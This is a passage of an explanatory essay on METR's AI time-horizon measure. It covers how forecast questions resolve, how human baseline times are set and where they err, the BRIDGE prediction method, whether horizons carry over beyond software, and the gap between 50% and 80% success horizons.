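The same model and test results can lead to three different outcomes. Under Rules A, the question settles as yes on 18 December, and the winners collect their money a month before the correction. Under Rules B, the judge has to decide whether TH2 is comparable with METR's mid-2025 tests. If it is, the figure on 28 February is 30 hours and the answer is no. If it isn't, the question is void.

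Rules B can also be more generous than Rules A. Suppose METR's evaluation takes longer, and METR publishes a figure of 36 hours on 10 January and never corrects it. The forecast then resolves no under Rules A, because the figure came ten days late, but yes under Rules B if the judge accepts TH2.

| What METR publishes | Rules A | Rules B, if TH2 is comparable | Rules B, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
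| 36 hours on 18 December, corrected to 30 hours on 20 January | Yes | No | Void |
| 36 hours on 10 January, with no correction | No | Yes | Void |

Neither set of rules covers figures that METR considers unreliable, such as any TH1.1 measurement above 16 hours. If METR published a figure of 40 hours and warned that it was unreliable, the forecast would still resolve to yes under Rules A.

A question writer could avoid most of these problems by naming the acceptable suites, setting one date on which to read METR's page, and deciding in advance how to treat an unreliable or missing figure. The measurements would still be noisy. The 2026 question on Manifold has separate thresholds at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 hours, which are about 5% apart, while METR considers differences of 10% to 20% too small to care about.

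### How the forecasts have fared

The Manifold question *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* settled only after its writer changed what it measured. It originally asked whether AI would take less than a year to go from more than 50% success on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes to the same success on tasks of one to four hours. METR was reporting a single horizon for each model, not success rates for these ranges. In September 2025 the writer decided to use the geometric mean of each range, 30 minutes and two hours.

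The writer counted from October 2024, starting with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a 29-minute horizon, just below the new threshold, to August 2025, when GPT-5 passed two hours. The question settled as yes. Other choices would probably have given the same answer. With thresholds at the top of each range, o3 would have passed 60 minutes in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 four hours by December.

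The forecast of a doubling in under seven months also came true comfortably. Traders gave it a 69% chance in spring 2025. METR added o3 to its page on 16 April, 51 days after the starting date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives o3's horizon as 1 hour 32 minutes, above the 80-minute bar. The question's writer had originally required a doubling of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own horizon (59 minutes), but a trader argued that this model was well above the trend. Under the original bar of 118 minutes, o3 and Grok 4 (1 hour 50 minutes) would both have fallen short, and the question would not have been settled until GPT-5 in August.

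Which software METR used mattered even for the 80-minute threshold. On Inspect, o3's time horizon was 78 minutes, so it would have missed the threshold, and the answer would have become yes four months later, with GPT-5.

Traders underestimated the February 2026 record. At one point they gave a 57% chance to 6 to 8 hours and only 13% to 8 to 16 hours, odds that make sense only before METR published its figure for Claude Opus 4.6. That figure was in the 8-to-16-hour range both before and after the March correction, so the correction didn't affect this question. On the question about the best horizon in 2026, the model's first published horizon passed the 12-hour threshold, but its corrected horizon fell one minute short.

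Expectations for August 2026 also rose. On Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, the chance traders gave to 12 hours or more went from 32% to 57%. METR's May figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, around 16 hours, is almost exactly on the boundary between the answers "12 to 16 hours" and "16 to 24 hours". A horizon of exactly 16 hours belongs to the higher one. The rules also don't specify whether an early version counts as a released model. The TH2 results came 20 days after the market's closing date, too late to help.

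Earlier questions about METR's tests had similar difficulties. On Metaculus, romeodean (2024) asked *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?*, and the site lists the answers as annulled. AI Digest's 2025 survey of 421 people included a question about METR's RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, but the result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the forecast would have been too low.

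Forecasts of the 80% horizon also look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters gave medians of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, but METR had already recorded 3 hours 6 minutes on TH1.1 in May. Even if the 80% horizon doubled only every seven months, it would be above six hours by the end of December. The medians could still be right if TH2 gives lower values or if METR's record model has no close successors. The May figure also seems to satisfy the Metaculus question, which needs only an estimate of three hours or more during 2026. Traders on Manifold had given this an 86% chance, and one had expected the question to be voided because the suite was running out of hard tasks.

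Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the 2025 survey, changed her mind about 2026 within weeks. On 14 January she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the record, at a little under five hours. The long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied a record somewhat below 20 hours, but she set her median higher because progress might have sped up.

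Then METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. Her January median would have needed only one more doubling in ten months. She now guessed that AI agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's suite by the end of the year. Reaching that would take about three doublings, or one every three and a half months.

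Cotra based this mainly on evidence other than the 12-hour figure, which she considered noisy. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thought agents already had a horizon above 100 hours on tasks as well specified as these.

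Cotra's revised forecast is conditional on METR being able to measure such a horizon, and she doubted that her colleagues could write enough long tasks in time. She also wondered whether the measure would still make sense for tasks that long, because several people can share a month-long project, unlike a one-hour bug fix. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size by dividing them up. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But dividing up projects could still make long horizons rise very quickly.

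Cotra's two forecasts therefore need different evidence. Her January forecast was about METR's number, so METR's published record at the end of December can settle it. A published record of 20 hours would count only slightly against her January median, and it wouldn't show that her 100-hour guess was wrong, because the suite might have been unable to measure a longer horizon. Cotra also changed her view of a question that is harder to measure. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, and other forecasters told her that this seemed a bit high. After Claude Opus 4.6, she thought 10% was about right, partly because she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out.

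## Whose working hours set the scale?

Every threshold in these forecast questions, from 80 minutes to 50 hours, is an amount of human time. An AI has a 12-hour horizon only if METR is right about which tasks take a person 12 hours. METR paid people to do most of the tasks and timed them, but it relied on estimates for the rest, which include most of the longest tasks.

### The people METR timed

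METR describes its baseliners as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, most of whom attended top-100 universities worldwide. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, with more among those who do software tasks than among those who do machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Nguyen and Fithian say the same program scores the baseliners' work and the agents' work.

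Most tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST. According to Witkin, the HCAST team recruited people to attempt its tasks mainly through the professional contacts of METR's employees. The recruits typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from a top-100 university. 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. For TH1.0, METR used 97 of the HCAST tasks and 286 successful attempts, about three per task.

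Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person also got their full rate multiplied by that average. Suppose the rate is $80 and the average is four hours. Someone who finishes first in three hours earns $240 in wages, $160 for succeeding and $320 for being fastest, for a total of $720. A slower baseliner who succeeds in five hours earns $560.

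According to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which summarises METR's original paper, some people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. Some HCAST tasks take up to 30 hours, so nobody could have finished those within such a limit.

Timing people is also expensive. In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on it and had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

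### From several timings to one human time

METR sets a task's human time at the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the product of their times is 8 and its cube root is 2, so the task's human time is two hours. An ordinary average would give 2 hours 20 minutes, because one slow person has more influence on it. In its January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR said that ordinary averages would raise the times by about 25%.

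METR leaves failed attempts out of its human completion times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task. They also report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (about 66 tasks), for example because too few people succeeded. For these, METR used an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

Most of the longest tasks have no measured human time. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.0, but on only 5 of the 31 in TH1.1 (January 2026). If Nguyen and Fithian count estimates the same way METR does, 84% of the long tasks have estimated times, compared with about 20% of the shorter ones.

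METR also changed the human completion times of 26 tasks when it moved to TH1.1, about one in six of the tasks it kept from TH1.0. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the guessed times for long tasks as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon literally.

### Errors that lengthen or shorten the times

METR thinks its human times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the exact field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's times suggest. This figure is second-hand and an upper bound, but even a gap of two or three times matters to a company. If its own staff would finish METR's 12-hour tasks in four hours, an AI with a 12-hour horizon can do tasks that take them four hours, with a success rate of about half.

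Leaving out failures has the opposite effect. Suppose five people would need 4, 6, 7, 10 and 14 hours for a task, and METR stops them after eight. Only the first three finish, and the geometric mean of their times is 5.5 hours, compared with 7.5 hours for all five. METR discards the evidence from the other two that the task can take more than eight hours.

METR acknowledged in its January note that treating a failure after some number of hours as evidence that the task takes longer would lengthen the human times. It left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on 29 November, and found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The author says that AI wrote practically all of the code, so the analysis needs an independent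 check.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* plots success rates against task length for people as well as AIs, and finds the longest tasks on which an AI is more reliable than the baseliners. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. METR gives little weight to the human success rates because it thinks baseliners had poor incentives to complete long tasks. The post argues that imperfect human data is still a better guide than a fixed 50% threshold. But if people gave up on long tasks because the pay wasn't worth the effort, this measure would show AIs overtaking them too early, and the 1.9 months would partly reflect METR's pay scheme.

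With about three successful timings per task, chance also matters, because one unusually quick person can make a task look much shorter than it is. METR calculates its published confidence intervals as if the human times were exact. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another independent reanalysis, does the same because it lacks the raw data, and warns that its own intervals are therefore too narrow. ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the times, and the intervals widened by only 14%.

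Random errors in the task times partly cancel out across many tasks, but an error shared by all the times doesn't. ErnestScribbler estimated how much baseliners differ from one another, and found that if all the times were wrong by that much in the same direction, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28 hours.

### Witkin's objections and METR's answers

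Witkin considers the timings too weak to support the chart. He argues that about three people per task, from one professional network, can't represent software engineers in general, let alone everyone. He also objects to paying them by the hour, because that rewards them for taking longer in an experiment meant to measure how long they take.

METR's January note addresses some of the same points without naming Witkin. In it, METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, and that other reasonable conventions could change horizons by more than 25%. METR says consistency mattered most. It also added random errors to the human times, and the results hardly changed.

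Witkin is right that METR hasn't measured how long the average software engineer takes. But the chart only requires that METR's hours mean the same thing for short tasks and long ones. If METR's contacts are all 30% faster than other engineers, every horizon is too short by the same proportion, and the trend is unaffected.

His point about pay is harder to dismiss. The bonus for being fastest encourages people to work fast only if they think they can win it. In the example above, everyone else who expects to succeed earns another $80 for each extra hour. But both bonuses grow in proportion to the task's average time, so the temptation to work slowly should be about as strong on a one-hour task as on an eight-hour one. Hourly pay would then make all the times too long by a similar percentage.

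Defenders of the chart also point to other benchmarks that show similar trends. Witkin replied on Transformer that many of these use annotators' guesses for task times, that their tasks are also unrealistic, and that AI companies train heavily for them. If these benchmarks share METR's errors, their agreement is weak evidence that METR is right.

### How a timing error changes a forecast

An error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affects forecasts that use its trend to predict when AI will be able to do a certain amount of work. It doesn't affect the outcome of a question about what METR will publish. If METR's page gives a horizon of 36 hours, a question with a 32-hour threshold settles as yes, even if the tasks really take people 20 hours.

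An error that is the same for every task changes the level of the chart and leaves the doubling time alone. An error that grows with the length of the task also changes the doubling time. Suppose that, with times in hours:

recorded time = (true time)^1.2

Doubling the true time then multiplies the recorded time by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so the recorded horizon grows faster than the true one. If the true horizon doubles in 4.8 months, the recorded one doubles 1.2 times in that period, or once every 4.0 months.

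| True human time | Recorded, if all times are twice too long | Recorded, if the error grows with length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 16 hours | 12 hours |
| 40 hours | 80 hours | 84 hours |
| **True doubling time of 4.8 months** | **4.8 months** | **4.0 months** |

The two errors affect a forecast differently. Suppose the recorded horizon is 12 hours, as for Claude Opus 4.6 (TH1.1, March 2026), and the recorded doubling time is 4.0 months. If all the task times are double their true values, the true horizon is 6 hours and the doubling time is still 4.0 months. If the error grows with task length, the true horizon is 7.9 hours and the true doubling time is 4.8 months.

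| Months until the true horizon reaches | If the recorded times are right | If all times are twice too long | If the error grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 15.2 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.3 |

The constant error delays both dates by four months. The growing error delays the first by about six months and the second by about nine, and the delay keeps increasing for longer jobs.

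METR argues that the long-run trend is safe because the tasks vary so widely in length. The longest take people about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, or roughly 13 doublings. If the error grew steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest, the range would appear to contain 14 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 7% too short. To produce the exponent of 1.2 in the example, the error would have to grow more than sixfold over the range. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports METR's argument, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

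Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has pointed out that most long tasks have estimated rather than measured human completion times, so a consistent error in the estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. On TH1.1, the longest horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is four doublings. If the task times were accurate at one hour but double the true time at 16 hours, the true increase was three doublings. The two models came out about 13.5 months apart, so a forecaster would calculate a doubling time of about 3.4 months when the true one was about 4.5.

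The chart could also understate how fast AI has progressed. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners had taken the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If so, the times for hard tasks are too short. The eight-hour limit would have a similar effect, because it cuts off few attempts at a one-hour task and many at a seven-hour one. The time newcomers spend reading instructions and files would too. If everyone needs half an hour for that, a task that would take regular staff 30 minutes appears to take twice as long, while an eight-hour task appears to take only 6% longer.

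Selection inflates the horizon, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if METR overestimated its human time. Correcting for this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). This is compatible with METR's January finding that random errors hardly matter, which concerned the overall trend. A few wrong times for the longest tasks barely change a six-year trend, but they can change the newest model's horizon by hours.

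### Human times for TH2

The longer tasks in TH2 make these problems harder to solve. Kinniment and colleagues cover the subject in an appendix called "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". The title refers to both estimates and timings, which the earlier suites also combined. Newsroom America reports that METR rated tasks by how long human testers took, but it describes the new long tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer.

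Cost is a reason to expect that human times for the longest tasks will be estimated rather than measured. At the HCAST rates, paying three people to spend 100 hours each on one task would cost $15,000 to $30,000 before bonuses. Ten such tasks would cost $150,000 to $300,000, at least roughly what METR spent on timing people for the original paper. Each person would also need two and a half working weeks per task, and some would fail.

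TH2 also has more open-ended tasks, for which it is less clear when a person has finished. METR's usual method averages the times of successful attempts, so it needs a way to decide which attempts succeeded. A program does this for HCAST tasks. If METR staff judge the work instead, a stricter judge will accept fewer attempts, probably the longer ones, which raises the task's human time even though the task hasn't changed.

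The most useful figure for a forecaster comparing TH2 with TH1.1 is the share of TH2's longest tasks whose times were measured rather than estimated. If that share is as low as in TH1.1, where it was 5 of 31, a change in the trend at the longest horizons could come from the estimates as easily as from the models.

### Predicting human times from AI results

*BRIDGE*, the February 2026 paper that predicts human times from model results, tries to avoid most of the cost of timing people. It collects the passes and failures of many models on METR's 170 tasks from TH1.0 and on four other benchmarks. These cover repairs to real software, machine-learning contests, professional work from 44 occupations and cybersecurity contests. It then fits an item response model:

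log-odds of success = *a* × (*θ* − *b*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. All of these numbers come from the models' results, so they are not yet tied to hours.

The hours come from METR. *BRIDGE* fits a straight line between each task's difficulty and the logarithm of METR's human time for it. The fit is good (R² of 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. The line then predicts the human time for any task that enough models have attempted, even if no person has.

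The predictions did fairly well against independent human data. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, they matched annotators' time brackets better than a simpler formula or estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the time of the first person or team to solve the challenge. The two language models' estimates were consistently too high on Cybench, so asking an AI how long a task takes people isn't a safe substitute for timing them. But the Cybench test left out every challenge that no model solved, so it doesn't show how well the method works on tasks beyond current models.

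*BRIDGE* found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months and was roughly two hours for the best model. It presents this as independent confirmation of METR's trend, but the trend isn't fully independent. Its doubling time depends on how fast ability rises, which comes from the models' results, and on how many hours each unit of ability represents, which comes from METR's human times:

doubling time = ln 2 / (slope of the line × monthly gain in ability)

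If METR's recorded times equal the true times raised to the power of 1.2, the slope is 1.2 times too steep, and the six-month doubling time should be 7.2 months. *BRIDGE* would have the same error, and its data would not show it. *BRIDGE* also uses METR's estimates for the long tasks.

The argument for using a straight line also depends on METR's trend. *BRIDGE* reasons that if AI ability rises steadily over time and METR's horizon grows exponentially, then ability must rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. The good fit is some evidence for this apart from METR's trend. But in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so it is little help in predicting whether a task takes a person 5 minutes or 25.

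The method can also overestimate how long people need for tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI. Suppose a clerk can copy figures from a badly scanned chart in five minutes, but most models fail. *BRIDGE* would rate the task as difficult and might predict that it takes a person five hours. When a later model learned to read such charts, *BRIDGE* would credit it with five-hour work. Timing a few people on each new kind of task would expose the mistake, but it would require some of the human studies that *BRIDGE* tries to avoid.

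## Does a horizon measured on software tasks hold for other work?

METR's suite mostly leaves out tasks like copying a badly scanned chart, which takes a clerk five minutes. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), more than two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 come from HCAST, which covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and some reasoning tasks. The rest are very short software actions and RE-Bench's machine-learning problems.

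One of the easier tasks is looking up a fact online, which takes a person about four minutes. One of the hardest is RE-Bench's eight-hour task of building a text-prediction model under restrictions. No task in the suite involves interacting with another person.

The mix of tasks affects the trend even within software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks to the suite, all from HCAST, and dropped 15. With the new suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (both figures predate the March correction). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Moving from software to law or nursing would change the tasks far more.

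### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. METR chose benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. Where it had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted a success curve much as it does for its own suite, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

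Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to work out both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks that take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes, and a model scores 80%. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is about 2 hours 16 minutes. If the true slope is 0.3, the horizon is about 9 hours 40 minutes.

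METR warned that these estimates could be far off when a model's horizon is much longer or shorter than the benchmark's typical task. When it tried the shortcut on its own suite, the results were within a factor of two of the original horizons, and usually within 25%, but the assumed slope came from that same suite.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and maths contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
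| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable, because METR used a separate method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR's software suite had a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months, near the middle of the range for tasks that consist mostly of reasoning. METR did not find growth that was clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

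The short horizons for computer use are harder to interpret. *OSWorld*, one of the two benchmarks, tests simple jobs on an ordinary desktop. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay on why AI hasn't automated more short tasks, reports that people took a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time. The best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the models may often have known what to do but clicked in the wrong place. METR noted that this might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's text directly.

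METR put computer use about two years behind reasoning. This fits the other figures, since a fiftyfold difference is between five and six doublings, which take about 23 months at four months each. But forecasters can't assume that every weak domain will follow two years later. OSWorld and WebArena were the only benchmarks with short horizons, and METR said it didn't know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

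The choice of benchmarks may also make progress look faster than it is. METR suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. It also expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on. METR had no benchmark for most of the skills used in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

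### Where length fails to predict success

A time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for AI. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplied their odds of failure by less than 1.28.

On video questions, success depended only weakly on the length of the video. On the Video-MME benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If its success rate kept falling at that pace, it would drop below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. To check whether long videos just contained more irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the footage needed to answer each question. Doubling the length of that footage lowered the success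 rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

Nguyen and Fithian cite this as a case where human time predicts AI success poorly, but METR tested the length of the video, not the time a person needs to answer. A person can skip through an hour-long video and answer in two minutes. METR couldn't find human timings for these benchmarks and said that such timings might predict success better.

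The relationship between length and difficulty can also be weak for programming. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs with their real prices. Price had no significant correlation with the success of OpenAI's o1, though one would expect a $1,000 job to take longer than a $100 one. METR still had no explanation for this in its January 2026 note on the method's limitations.

### Office work, law and health care

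The broadest test outside software came a year later, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They collected 12,078 specific examples of 6,648 such tasks and gave each example to 5 of 41 language models.

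People with experience of the job judged whether each example was realistic, reported how long it takes, and rated each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager might. A score of 7 or more meant the employer could use the answer without edits. The models scored at least 7 on 60% of answers, and matched or beat an average worker 49.7% of the time. Most of the tasks take people between one and ten hours.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. With human time in minutes, the fitted curve is approximately:

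log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(human time)

A task that takes ten times as long has a success rate only about seven percentage points lower. The table compares this curve with that of the example AI used earlier to explain METR's formula. That AI has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length and a horizon of 256 minutes.

| Human time of the task | Example AI on METR's formula | Curve from Mertens and colleagues |
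|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 78% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 51% | 59% |
| 16 hours | 24% | 55% |

The time horizon becomes almost meaningless on such a flat curve. The 50% horizon would be about 100 hours, while the 80% horizon would be about three seconds, shorter than any task in the survey. These models, from 2024 and 2025, failed about a third of the 15-minute tasks, so the 50% horizon alone would give the misleading impression that they could handle two and a half weeks of office work.

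A flat curve also makes progress in horizons look very fast. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. But on their curve, a gain of only about two percentage points in the success rate doubles the 50% horizon, compared with about 15 points at METR's typical slope. The models' success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates at a fixed task length.

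They describe METR's pattern as a crashing wave, in which AI suddenly becomes able to do tasks of a certain length. They call the pattern they found a rising tide, in which AI improves on tasks of all lengths at once. If recent progress continues, they project that the best models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

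### Is the difference really about software?

Mertens and colleagues checked several other explanations for the flat curve. They fitted their formula to METR's data and got a slope of 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, four times as steep as their own. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, which might make its curve steeper, but the slope was still 0.99 without the shortest tasks. METR's average slope of 0.6 for each doubling equals about 2.0 for each tenfold increase. The 1.08 slope is probably lower because they fitted one curve to strong and weak models together. Errors in the workers' reported times could also flatten a curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

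They think the main reason is probably that METR's tasks, such as finding a bug or implementing a known algorithm, are more predictable. But their own results by occupation group suggest that the subject matter isn't the whole explanation. The slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.29, almost the same as for all jobs together. If software work explained METR's steep curve, the curve for these jobs should have been steeper too.

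The test format also differed. The prompt had to contain all the necessary information, so a model didn't have to open files, search a codebase or question a colleague. If the ten hours a task takes a worker include that effort, much of the task is already done when the model starts. The models also had to answer in no more than 700 words, whereas METR's agents can run programs and correct mistakes over many steps. The study shows that the time a task takes a person can be a weak predictor of success in realistic work, but it can't separate the effect of the occupation from that of the format.

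In 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, the relationship between task length and success was too weak to distinguish from zero. The result for lawyers and other legal workers means little because it rests on only 600 ratings and is very uncertain. For doctors, nurses and other health care practitioners, there were 5,235 ratings, and a tenfold increase in length probably lowers the success rate by no more than about five percentage points. A forecast that AI will move from one-hour to ten-hour tasks in health care is therefore little help in predicting which tasks it will be able to do.

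### Can an AI with a 12-hour horizon do 12 hours of work?

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1 after the March 2026 correction. Suppose an insurance company wants to use it to process claims through an old desktop program. If the difference METR found in 2025 still applied, the horizon for this work would be 40 to 100 times shorter, or about 7 to 18 minutes. Models may have improved faster at using screens than at coding since then, but the company can't determine that from the software horizon.

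The difference can be just as large for physical work. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes, while the same model's horizon on TH1.0 was about two hours. The horizon can also be longer outside software. *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

Even if the company's work were all programming, 12 hours of it might not be a 12-hour task by METR's measure, because its human times are those of newcomers to a project. Longer horizons are even harder to interpret. If an AI had a three-year horizon, METR wouldn't know whether it could replace someone on a three-year project, with or without regular feedback from a manager, because no task in the suite tests either case.

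Many of these problems don't arise when a forecast question is only about coding. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI success well on METR's software suite, except for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's cross-domain study found an even stronger relationship on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. It is therefore reasonable to use METR's horizon to forecast when AI will complete well-specified programming tasks that take a person 40 hours.

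TH1.1 isn't purely a coding test, so a model that improves only at cybersecurity contests gets a longer horizon without becoming a better programmer. METR publishes the results behind its chart, so the judge of a forecasting question could recompute the horizon from the software tasks alone. But using fewer tasks would widen the confidence interval, and TH1.1 already has few long tasks.

A horizon for coding is a weaker guide to when AI will automate AI research, although many people use it for that purpose. Research combines several kinds of work, and OpenAI found in 2026 that its own agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The tasks in these groups may also differ in length, so the percentages aren't a clean comparison of skills. METR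 expects the date of full automation to depend on the last skills that AI learns, and a single horizon averaged over many tasks doesn't identify them.

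## Does it matter whether the bar is 50 or 80 percent success?

Even for software work, few employers would hand over a job to an AI that fails half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it predicts the AI will complete 80% of the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (TH1.1, May 2026), the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. The claim that this model can do eight-hour tasks is therefore true at 50% success but not at 80%.

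### What a 50% success rate means

A model with a two-hour 50% horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon (TH1.0), METR found that the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

This limits how much an AI gains from trying again. Suppose GPT-5 has an even chance of solving each task in the mixed third. Two more attempts help with those tasks but not with the ones it never solves, so it can't solve more than two thirds of all the tasks, however many attempts it makes.

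| Attempts allowed | Solved at least once, if every attempt is a coin toss | Solved at least once, on GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |

Retrying also requires a way to tell which attempt succeeded. METR's tasks have a scoring program, but a company that receives three different answers may have to check all three.

GPT-5 isn't unusual in this respect, since Nguyen and Fithian found unanimous results in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts across TH1.1. They would expect 60% if the attempts were independent. That is much higher than the roughly 3% for six coin tosses because many tasks in the suite are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI, so its attempts at them would nearly always agree. The agreement beyond 60% must come from tasks where the success curve gives the AI a middling chance.

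Consistency also makes repeated success more likely. An AI with an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt would succeed five times in a row on only 3% of tasks, but with GPT-5's pattern of results it would do so on about 34%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would need a 91% success rate on each one. If its results are as consistent as those on METR's tasks, its average could be much lower.

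### Calculating the 80% horizon

Both horizons come from the same success curve, on which the log-odds of success fall by the slope *b* each time the human time doubles. At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The gap between the two horizons is therefore:

gap in doublings = 1.386 / *b*

For the example curve with *a* = 4.8 and *b* = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 256 minutes. The 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter, a factor of about five, which makes it about 52 minutes. The same calculation gives the horizon for any other success level *p* if ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) replaces 1.386.

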